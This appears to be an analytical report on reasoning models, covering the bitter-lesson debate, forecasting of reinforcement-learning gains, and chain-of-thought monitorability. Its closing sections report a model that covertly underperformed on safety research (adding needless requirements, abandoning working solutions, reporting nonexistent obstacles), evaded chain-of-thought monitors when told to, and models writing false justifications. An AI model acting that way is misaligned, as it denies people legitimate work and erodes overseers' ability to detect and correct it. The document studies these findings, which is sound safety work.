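Karpathy and Sutton's disagreement is partly about what counts as human knowledge. A designer understood a rule such as "add a point where three lines meet" and wrote it into a program. Nobody made that kind of choice about what a base model would learn from its text. Karpathy's position seems more reasonable if the bitter lesson is a warning about hand-written rules, and Sutton's if it is a warning about any dependence on what people already know.

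Silver is now trying to settle the matter by experiment. He left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which is scaling up reinforcement learning with "no pre-training, no human data", according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. In a 2026 announcement by NVIDIA, which is helping to build the company's training system, Silver said that researchers had largely solved the "easier problem" of building systems that know what humans already know, and that the harder one is to build systems that discover new knowledge for themselves. These statements describe a plan and come from people with money invested in it. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that many researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and some at Google DeepMind, still think language models can go a long way.

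### New ideas and hybrid systems

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks progress again depends on ideas. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said pretraining had given companies a low-risk way to invest, because more data and computation reliably produced a better model. But the data is finite, and he doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He concluded that the field was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

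His main complaint is that models generalise much worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and will probably have the better career. Companies train models like the first student, he said, and may choose training tasks partly to raise scores on particular tests. That could help explain why the models' economic effect has been smaller than their high scores would suggest.

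Sutskever also expects a return to value functions, such as the value model in PPO, because they let a model learn from a dead end long before it gives an answer. He thinks DeepSeek's doubts about training them showed a lack of faith in deep learning. But he told Patel that anything a value function can do is also possible without one, "just more slowly", and on this view a designed component saves computation but doesn't make anything new possible.

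Three days after the interview appeared, Sutskever clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). Higher benchmark scores since then therefore don't refute him. He has not said publicly what is missing, which makes his claim hard to test. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion on the premise that research matters more than size.

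Another objection comes from chess, which Sutton used as an example of his lesson. The blog post *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* points out that the best chess program of recent years is a hybrid. Leela learned chess by playing itself on a huge scale, starting with only the rules of the game. Its rival Stockfish had a very efficient search but relied on human-written rules to judge positions. Stockfish's developers replaced those rules with a neural network hundreds of times smaller than the largest Leela network. Stockfish, which can run on a phone, then overtook Leela.

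Stockfish is a good counterexample to the idea that the larger learned system always wins. It is a weaker counterexample to Sutton's essay, which favours two general methods, search and learning. Stockfish relies on search, and it improved when learning replaced human judgement. Unlike reasoning in ordinary text, chess also has exact rules for what counts as a move.

The post's other example is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network with only 27 million parameters that its developers trained for specific tasks. They reported 40.3% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, higher than some large general models scored at the time. Nobody had confirmed that result when the post appeared, and general models have since scored far higher.

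The post makes a more lasting point when it notes that the fields Sutton discusses all have clear objectives. A chess program either wins or loses, but most companies struggle to define good work, let alone measure it. The gains from reasoning models fit this limit, since they were clearest in mathematics and programming, where a program could check the answer.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

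People who say reasoning models prove the bitter lesson often combine three claims: that simple methods beat structured ones, that trial and error beats theory, and that scale beats ideas.

The claim about simplicity has the best support, but it applies mainly to designed parts that tell a model how to solve a problem or that pick among its answers. These have tended to become unnecessary as models improved, as o1-ioi's selection procedure did. Parts that define success have lasted better. AlphaProof could not have learned without Lean's checks, and DeepSeek had to add expert grades and a second judge when it moved from final answers to proofs. If Sutskever is right, a team can replace the first kind of part with more computation. More computation can't replace the parts that define success, because more attempts don't help if nobody can tell which ones succeeded.

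Trial and error clearly did better than theory in one sense, since experiments found the method before anyone could show that it would work. But researchers had no well-developed theory of reasoning in language models to use instead. Analysis did help when there was something to analyse. For example, Liu and colleagues found the length bias by examining the training formula.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that scale beats ideas. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning cost only about a thirtieth as much as training its base model, so a comparatively small addition produced the new gain. In the DeepSearch experiment, changing the method helped more than further ordinary training. Scale still mattered, because the same reward failed on smaller general models. Most plausibly, a fairly old idea began to work once large base models existed. This agrees with Sutton's explanation of why simple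 methods win, but on this reading the gains depended on both scale and ideas.

Sutton is less committed to the lesson than many of his readers are. He told Patel that it was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and need not hold for the next 70 years.

### What developers had to know

A simple method can succeed because people understood when to use it. Suppose a team trains a model on the pencil problem with a checker that accepts any answer containing the number 25. The model could earn the full reward by listing every number from 1 to 100. The algorithm would be the same as DeepSeek's, but the model would learn nothing useful about subtraction.

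DeepSeek avoided failures of this kind by choosing rewards that were hard to exploit and leaving out problems it couldn't check reliably. It also needed a base model that could already solve some of the problems.

Choosing training problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model takes similar judgement. Sutskever has heard that all the major companies now have teams that only produce new training tasks. Sutton, too, credits people when a model generalises well. He told Patel that this happens because researchers kept trying things until they found an approach that generalised.

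Nearly all of this is knowledge of how to train the models. Much of it came from failed experiments, and none of it required knowing what changes inside the network. It was still valuable. Before DeepSeek published its method, capable teams with access to the research literature spent months on more elaborate designs. Afterwards, other laboratories could reproduce the approach fairly quickly. The success of reasoning models is therefore evidence that developers who understand their tools can make large gains without understanding what those tools change inside the network.

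## Could the jump have been predicted?

Developers may be able to forecast a gain they can't explain. Forecasting can mean predicting whether a new method will work, how much it will improve performance once someone has found it, or which abilities will improve. The abilities o1 learned surprised even its developers. Since then, researchers have become fairly good at extrapolating the performance curve of a training run that is already going well, but they are much worse at predicting what else the trained model will be able to do.

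### How large the jump was

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. Epoch AI therefore combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one number, which it describes in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A model gets a high value by doing well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. Statistical models of this kind, which psychologists developed for exams, usually have the form

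expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Fitting all the scores together lets Epoch compare two models that never took the same test.

The table shows some of the highest scores to date in a 2026 edition of Epoch AI's index, which fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

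| Release | Model | Index | Rise since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 3.8 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 7.3 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 12.5 |

The best score rose 3.8 points in fifteen months and then 12.7 points in six. OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview on the same day, and o1-preview scored slightly lower, at 135.8. According to Epoch, the best score has since risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length.

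These figures are imprecise. The 90% interval for o1-preview runs from 132.2 to 139.3, and scores shift a little between editions. The forum post *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the distance between two scores depends partly on modelling assumptions. A rise from 130 to 140 may not be as large an improvement as a rise from 150 to 160, so any claim that progress "doubled in speed" depends on the scale. A sudden rise of more than 12 points after a year of little change is harder to attribute to measurement error or the choice of scale.

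METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a more concrete unit, the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to the website Globaia, it grew from 2 seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and 89 days since 2024. A correction to its method in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so its measurements can't show whether the latest models have kept to the trend.

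### Whether reasoning models caused it

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began growing 90% faster in April 2024, five months before o1-preview was released. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. If the date is right, the release of o1 can't have started the acceleration.

The date is uncertain, though. Epoch AI's method assumes a single break, and it acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous. One data point may also have made the estimated date earlier. The table behind the April estimate lists Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with a score of 132.3 and a date of May 2024, which would have made it the best model of that spring by a wide margin. The later edition lists two versions of the model separately, with scores of 127.2 for the May version and 132.7 for the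 late September version. With those dates, most of the rise in 2024 came with or after o1.

Some of the speed-up came earlier. The best score rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 130.0 in June, and neither Gemini nor reasoning models contributed to that rise. Non-reasoning models then continued to improve, reaching 137.6 with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, a gain of 11 points in a year. Distillation from reasoning models may have contributed to the later part of that gain. Epoch AI suspects this of Grok-3, whose non-reasoning version did well on the 2025 AIME.

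Other measures fit o1's release better. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested several curves by how well each predicted data not used to fit it. It found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures (the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks), "seemingly driven by reasoning models".

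Pairs of related models give a more direct estimate of what reasoning training contributed. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which share a base model and came out less than a month apart, score 133.1 and 139.7 on the index. Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B in July 2025, one trained to reason at length, and their scores differ by 5.7 points. Reasoning training therefore seems to have added about six points, close to the rise between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. A single gain of that size can explain a jump in September 2024, but not why the best score kept rising by 14 points a year afterwards. Reasoning training, or something else, must have kept improving.

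### What a training curve can forecast

OpenAI published two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME, one against computation spent on training and one against computation spent on each answer. Both have a logarithmic horizontal axis, and the points lie close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in computation added roughly the same number of percentage points. This trend can't continue forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. OpenAI also left the numbers off the horizontal axes, so outsiders could see that the gains were regular but could not calculate what the next model would score.

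Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, published a method with the numbers included. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours training models on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They held back 1,000 problems, tested the model on these every 100 steps, and fitted the results to an S-shaped curve:

R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

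R is the share of attempts that succeed after C GPU-hours of training, and R_0 is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches, C_mid is the number of GPU-hours needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

For their longest run, on an 8-billion-parameter model, they fitted the curve to results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours. The fit gave A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909. At 50,000 hours, C_mid/C is 0.218. Raising this to the power B gives 0.075, so the model has made 1/1.075, or 93%, of its possible gain. The last column of the table assumes the model started at 30%.

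| GPU-hours | Share of the possible gain | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 46% | 46% |
| 25,000 | 80% | 58% |
| 50,000 | 93% | 62% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 64% |

Khatri and colleagues then continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the new results lay close to the curve. They did the same with a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, fitting a curve to results from the first 16,000 GPU-hours and checking it against results up to 45,000.

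The forecasts were accurate but fairly easy. According to the fitted curves, both models had made about 90% of their possible gain before the forecast began. In the example, a prediction of no further change after 50,000 hours would have been wrong by less than two points, and Khatri and colleagues give 0.02 as the margin of error for the ceiling itself. Forecasting 100,000 hours from the first 5,000 would have been a much harder test.

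The forecast also depends on the kind of curve chosen. Developers usually describe pretraining with a power law, here R = A − D/C^B. A power law fitted to the same data from 1,500 to 50,000 hours predicts that the model will eventually solve every problem. If the fit starts at 5,000 hours instead, the predicted ceiling falls to 74%. The S-shaped curve gives a ceiling of 64.5% either way, which is a good reason to prefer it. But the researchers could confirm that choice only because they had the long run to compare it with.

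The method is more useful for choosing between training procedures. Runs with small batches of problems improve faster at first but reach a lower ceiling, and the fitted curves can show this before runs with larger batches overtake them. But the curve applies only to a run that stays stable. A version of DeepSeek's procedure broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many answers hit the length limit. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, because the programs generating answers and those updating the weights had been computing slightly different probabilities. A forecaster using a curve from before this fix would have confidently predicted a ceiling about nine points too low.

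A curve also can't be used to forecast a run that hasn't started to improve. DeepSeek's early attempts on smaller general models produced no meaningful gain on the AIME, and nobody could have extrapolated from them to R1-Zero.

### Tests in 2026

Much of the difficulty lies in the base model, which Khatri and colleagues held fixed. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied it in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained small models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it got every move right.

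Models that better predicted human moves after pretraining tended to solve more puzzles after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models with more pretraining also improved faster. The same pattern appeared in a language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. In 2024, nobody could forecast how much a given base model would gain from being trained to reason, and these results are a step towards doing so. However, Shen and colleagues could not forecast where performance would level off. They report that nobody can identify this level reliably until a run is long enough for the curve to flatten, and most of their runs were too short.

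Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested forecasts for subjects other than the one used in training. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics and another on mathematics with some programming. After fitting curves to the first 200 steps, they continued training to step 350, which brought the total computation to nearly twice as much. They compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the two were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps.

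Afterwards, the copy trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the other levelled off in line with the S-shaped curve. The early results gave little basis for choosing between the line and the curve. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average of all the tests, but much less reliable for programming and planning.

Cheng and colleagues also derive both curves from a simplified model in which training shifts probability towards strategies that work. If correct, the derivation would link prediction to mechanism. But it supports the mechanism only weakly, because it covers a limited stretch of training, and many different processes look like a straight line over a short enough stretch.

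Forecasting is less advanced in reinforcement learning outside language models. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) used small experiments in the game Craftax to forecast the results of larger ones. It found that the fitted laws were accurate, but that the best use of computation did not follow one simple law throughout training. A difficulty specific to reinforcement learning is that the training data comes from the model's own attempts, so it keeps changing.

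### Ord's argument that reinforcement learning is inefficient

Even an accurate curve may show that further gains would require too much compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues this in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), on the grounds that the reward provides little information.

In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 16 bits of information, and Ord estimates that about 3 of those bits are new to a model that can already guess most of the text. A right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit for a whole answer. If the answer has 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, and pretraining supplies about 30,000 times as much. For an agent that writes a million tokens before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, pretraining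 supplies about 3 million times as much per token. The reward conveys a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. At a 90% success rate it conveys about 0.47 bits, and at 1% about 0.08.

Ord himself lists several weaknesses in this argument. The figures are upper limits, and a model may not absorb all the information it receives in either kind of training. Developers can give partial credit, which conveys more than one bit. Some information is also more useful than the rest, since a model gains little from learning the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website. R1-Zero's large gain on the AIME supports this last point, because it took less than a megabyte of reward information. Anyone who used the information argument before o1 to forecast its scores would probably have predicted a failure.

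Ord also argues that much of the gain came from longer answers. He compared OpenAI's two charts for o1, which both appear to cover a hundredfold increase in computation. Using a hundred times as much computation on each answer raised AIME accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. He estimates that ten times as much training brings the same benefit as letting the model write about three times as much. The difference matters because a developer pays for training once but for longer answers every time someone uses the model.

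At first, scaling up reinforcement learning still added little to total training compute, because it used so little compared with pretraining. If a developer uses 100 units of compute on pretraining and 1 on reinforcement learning, ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110. If it already uses 100 on each, the same tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100. Ord thought in October 2025 that the leading companies were approaching this point and could manage perhaps one more tenfold increase.

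There are several replies:

- The two sources of gain are hard to separate. Before reasoning training, models benefited little from being able to write more, so the longer answers are useful largely because of the training. Ord accepts that the training made them possible.
- The exchange rate between training and answer length isn't fixed. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, Llama-4 Scout did better than the smaller model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning.
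- More reinforcement learning can become a better investment as budgets grow. For the smallest chess model that Shen and colleagues examined in this way, the best share of computation to spend on it rose from 5% to 32%. But these budgets were tiny, and they measured the cost of training without the cost of longer answers.
- Epoch AI, answering an earlier essay by Ord, expected companies to go on dividing computation fairly evenly between building models and running them, as they had after previous innovations. It called this a guess.

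Progress has not slowed since Ord wrote. The best score on Epoch's index rose from 150.3 in October 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, faster than the average since o1. This is evidence against a forecast that gains would soon end, but weaker evidence against the argument about cost. Ord expected companies to keep making progress by having models write longer answers, and the index doesn't record how much computation a model used for its score. Companies also rarely disclose how they divide their training budgets, so outsiders can't tell whether reinforcement learning, pretraining or something else produced the later gains.

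### Which abilities improved

Early in 2025, Epoch AI predicted that reasoning models would do best on tasks where pretraining text contains a lot of relevant information and solutions are easy to check. Mathematics and programming contests meet both conditions. Video editing meets neither, because much of an editor's skill isn't written down and judging an edit takes time. Epoch AI therefore expected great progress in mathematics, with reliable control of computers coming much later. It gave roughly a 3 in 5 chance that by the end of 2027 an AI system would prove arbitrary theorems better than any top mathematician.

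The forecast for mathematics looks good so far, since general models reached the gold-medal threshold at the olympiad a few months later, though the forecast's deadline has not passed. The forecast for computer control is harder to grade because the article set no threshold for "reliable".

Ord expects the gains from reinforcement learning to be narrower than those from pretraining. A model that learns to predict internet text also learns about subjects its developers weren't targeting, such as fashion and Ming dynasty politics. He points out that the public discovered abilities in GPT-3 and GPT-4 that the developers had not known about. Reinforcement learning has often produced great skill at one task and little elsewhere. DeepMind hoped that training a program on one Atari game would help it learn others, but found that it usually made learning them harder.

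Experiments by Cheng and colleagues partly support him. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not help on every task. The gain in mathematics was therefore a poor predictor of changes in other subjects.

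Their explanation is that training changes how often a model uses each strategy. They compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts at each, and used a language model to sort the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In one programming problem, all 16 answers before training compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 after training used binary search, which is faster. This kind of shift helps on tasks where the favored strategy works and hurts on tasks that need a strategy the model now rarely uses.

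If this is right, forecasting which other abilities will improve requires knowing what the training strengthens, what the new task needs and what the base model already tended to do. Knowing these things is much closer to understanding the mechanism than extending a curve is. But the evidence comes from two fairly small models and 200 steps of training, and companies that train on many subjects at once may see fewer losses.

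### Forecasts and outcomes

Anyone who extended the trend in June 2024 would have missed the jump. The best score on Epoch's index reached 142.7 by December. At the pace since GPT-4's release, it would have reached about 131.5, or about 134 at Epoch's higher estimate of 8 points a year, which includes uncertain data from before 2023.

People using their judgement didn't do much better. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for superforecasters (people with an excellent record on other questions) and subject specialists. The superforecasters gave an AI system a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what later happened, and the specialists 24.6%. In 2026 the institute reported that recent benchmark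 results suggested the median expert on its newer panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

The olympiad forecast is weak evidence about whether anyone could have predicted reasoning models. Google DeepMind's formal systems came within one point of gold in 2024 without the method behind o1, so someone could have expected a gold medal without knowing anything about reasoning models. The forecasters misjudged how fast AI would improve at mathematics, whatever the method. Four questions are also too few to judge a group's accuracy, particularly when a single advance can decide several of them.

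Other forecasters overestimated progress. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. When it graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that progress on the measurable ones had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI predicted that progress would accelerate in 2025, partly because companies had spent so little on reinforcement learning and could easily spend more. The best score on Epoch's index rose by 12.4 points that year, compared with 16.5 points in 2024, but METR's time horizons fit his prediction better.

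These groups had different information. Participants in the 2022 tournament had to allow for methods that did not exist yet, and most allowed too little. *AI 2027* appeared after o1 and R1 had shown that the method worked, so it had to estimate how quickly the method would improve. It overestimated the pace, but its error was smaller. This fits the evidence from training curves, which researchers can use to project a gain only after it has begun.

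### Why a steady average can hide a sudden gain

Even a perfect forecast of the index would leave a lot unknown about any one task, as the formula behind such indexes shows. Suppose the best model improves by a steady 14 points a year, and a benchmark separates models sharply, with a = 0.5. Over three years, the best model's score on that benchmark might go as follows.

| Time | Capability minus difficulty | Score |
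|---|---|---|
| Start | −21 | 0.003% |
| After one year | −7 | 3% |
| After two years | +7 | 97% |
| After three years | +21 | 99.997% |

The index rises by the same amount every year, but almost all of the change on this benchmark comes in the second year. Averaging many benchmarks of different difficulty smooths out these jumps because they happen at different times. The same effect appeared on a real test, the AIME, where accuracy rose from 12% with GPT-4o to 74% with o1, while the index rose by about 14 points, roughly a year's progress at the recent pace.

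The average of a single training run can also hide differences between subjects. When Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and programming together, its performance in the two subjects followed separate curves. The model made half of its possible gain in programming by about 1,700 GPU-hours, compared with 2,900 for mathematics, but then took much longer to approach its ceiling in programming.

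Forecasting when scores on a particular benchmark will jump requires knowing the benchmark's difficulty as well as the trend in the index. While every model scores close to zero, the scores show only that the benchmark is far too hard for current models. The jump could come next year or in five years. In this example, by the time the best model reaches 3%, the jump is less than a year away.

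## Readable reasoning: a safety benefit that was not fully understood

Developers trained reasoning models to get more answers right. A side effect useful to safety researchers is that the chain of thought is mostly in ordinary language, so a person or a second model can read it for signs of cheating or deception. Monitorability is the researchers' term for how well an overseer can do this.

An overseer who can read a model's reasoning doesn't have to explain its internal computations, so monitorability seemed to offer a way around the last step of the argument about understanding. But researchers only partly understood why the reasoning text was informative, and they need to know that to judge how long it will stay informative.

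### Why a model might need to write

A language model processes text in a fixed number of layers, and each layer builds on the results of the layers below it. A model with 100 layers can therefore perform at most 100 dependent steps before it produces a token. That token enters at the bottom layer, where the next round of computation can build on it. If the model writes 1,000 tokens, the longest possible chain of dependent steps grows from 100 to about 100,000.

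The pencil problem takes so few steps that a strong model can give the answer, 25, immediately. A long proof takes too many steps for a single pass, so the model has to store intermediate results as text. The same should be true of a complicated plan to cheat, so a monitor would see at least part of the plan, as long as the words keep their ordinary meaning.

The need to reason in text can fade. A better base model may get more done in each pass. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) points out that a larger model also does more computation per token, which gives it more room to reason in its activations instead. Developers can also use a design called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer, in which the network passes the same text through some of its layers several times before it writes the next token. In a 100-layer network, two passes through all the layers would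 allow 200 dependent steps per token.

A model that needs to write out its reasoning may still be able to control how it writes it. Researchers therefore measure how well a model performs without any chain of thought and how well it follows instructions about the form of its chain of thought. They call the second ability controllability. An increase in either ability is a bad sign for monitoring.

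### The warning and the first measurements

In July 2025, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations published a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), in which they called readable reasoning a "unique opportunity" for AI safety. They accepted that monitors would miss some misbehaviour and warned that the opportunity might be fragile. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), they asked developers to publish measurements of monitorability and to consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

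OpenAI published its first large set of measurements that December. It built 13 evaluations of three kinds:

- Researchers changed something about a task, for instance by adding a hint, and a monitor had to work out from the chain of thought whether the change had affected the answer.
- Experts listed the few possible ways to solve a problem, and the monitor had to identify the steps the model had taken.
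- The monitor had to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether a program cheated on its tests.

The accompanying paper, *Monitoring monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of true cases it catches by the share of other cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing.

In almost every setting, monitors did much better with the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and answers. Longer chains were easier to monitor. Most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, although scores were very low on a test of whether monitors could detect reasoning about sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

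OpenAI also looked at how training affects monitorability. During two of its large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little. To study pretraining, it trained models with amounts of computation that varied a hundredfold and gave them all the same reinforcement learning problems. At equal capability, a smaller model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. This fits the argument from layers, since the larger model has less need for text.

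The evidence was thin in places. OpenAI trained each model in the family only once, and one was well off the trend. OpenAI also warned that two reinforcement learning runs could not rule out harm from much larger ones.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, measured how well models can control their chains of thought. Researchers gave 13 reasoning models ordinary benchmark problems with an instruction about how to write the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. OpenAI reported that the models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they had broken the instruction, then broke it again.

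The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports a higher maximum, 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's range covers only what it called current frontier models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about a year old by then, which probably explains the difference. Models followed similar instructions about their final answers between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time, so they could usually understand what the researchers wanted.

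Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning and harder problems reduced it. Reinforcement learning appeared to reduce it too. In one version of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3, trained on mathematics, controllability fell more than tenfold during training. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at that point, but added that "we do not yet understand why current reasoning models’ controllability is low". It therefore treated the measurement as an early warning and promised to report it for future models.

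### Whether the written reasoning causes the answer

A chain of thought can be easy to read and still have little to do with how the model reached its answer. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

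The rest of a model's reasoning can still be relevant when it leaves out a hint. Exame also reports that Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other measures.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested the link more directly. They cut off a model's reasoning after each token k and made it answer at once. If p_k is the probability of its original answer at that point, and p_T the probability after all T tokens, then the causal importance of the reasoning is

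CIR = (1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T),

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are and is zero when they are equal.

Suppose a model's probability of answering 25 to the pencil problem is 0.1 throughout the first half of its reasoning, before it writes 84, and 0.95 from then on. Its score is about 0.31 bits. If the probability instead stays at 0.9 from the start until the last token, the score is below 0.01 bits, because the text hardly affects the answer.

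The researchers also tested whether the reasoning was complete enough for someone else to follow. They removed the answer from the text and had GPT-4o-mini predict it twice, once with the original question and once without. The reasoning passed if the two predictions matched. "7 × 12 = 84, and 84 − 59" would pass, but "multiply the packs, then subtract" would probably fail, because it leaves out the numbers.

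Yu and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of task, rewarding only the final answer. Causal importance fell on 19 of them, and completeness fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, which suggests that the model had largely settled on its answer before it began to reason. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

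This is probably because many of the tasks didn't require written reasoning. When the researchers trained the model to answer directly, it did about as well or better on the tasks where both measures had ended low. Rewarding correct answers can therefore improve accuracy without making the model depend on the reasoning it writes. The experiment used small models that had not previously learned to reason at length, so its percentages are weak evidence about frontier models. In this setting, the researchers could also fix the problem by first training the model on a small amount of good written solutions or by adding a reward for the two measures. Either change raised both measures, and the added reward did not reduce accuracy.

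### What OpenAI reported about Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra was less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed it to avoid detection, it succeeded in some tests.

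The change in controllability was large. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports the rates on a suite of more than 13,000 tasks, for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long.

| Model | Instructions about the chain of thought followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These rates are not exactly comparable with those from March because controllability depends on length. But a forecaster relying on the March study would have predicted that more reinforcement learning would keep controllability low.

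The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. Even monitors that could see Astra's actions as well as its chain of thought did significantly worse than they had with Sol at most output lengths.

The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Astra and found that it could solve much harder problems than its predecessors without showing its reasoning. Its raw reasoning was also more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret. The institute had limited time to test the model, and it noted that some of the mathematics problems may have been in Astra's training data, in which case the results would overstate its ability to solve problems without written reasoning.

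Other results were more reassuring. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, so the risk may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning, as expected from the argument from layers. This is only a partial safeguard, because a harmful decision may take little reasoning even when the task around it takes a lot. OpenAI also reported that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Astra could have received fewer flags because it behaves better or because it is harder to monitor, so the flag count can't be judged separately from how easily Astra can be monitored.

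In November, OpenAI reported a case from its own research work in which the chain of thought was little help. On safety research tasks, Astra added unnecessary requirements, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. Most of these sessions contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors had not flagged them as misbehaviour. A report quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* describes a test in which Astra completed about 10% of the scored items when researchers presented coding tasks as safety research, and 16% when they presented matched tasks as capabilities work.

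Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. There may have been no explicit decision for the model to write down. Researchers discovered the problem from the quality of the work, and the written reasoning usually didn't explain it. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even better at avoiding this kind of monitoring in some tests.

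### The dispute over Astra's architecture

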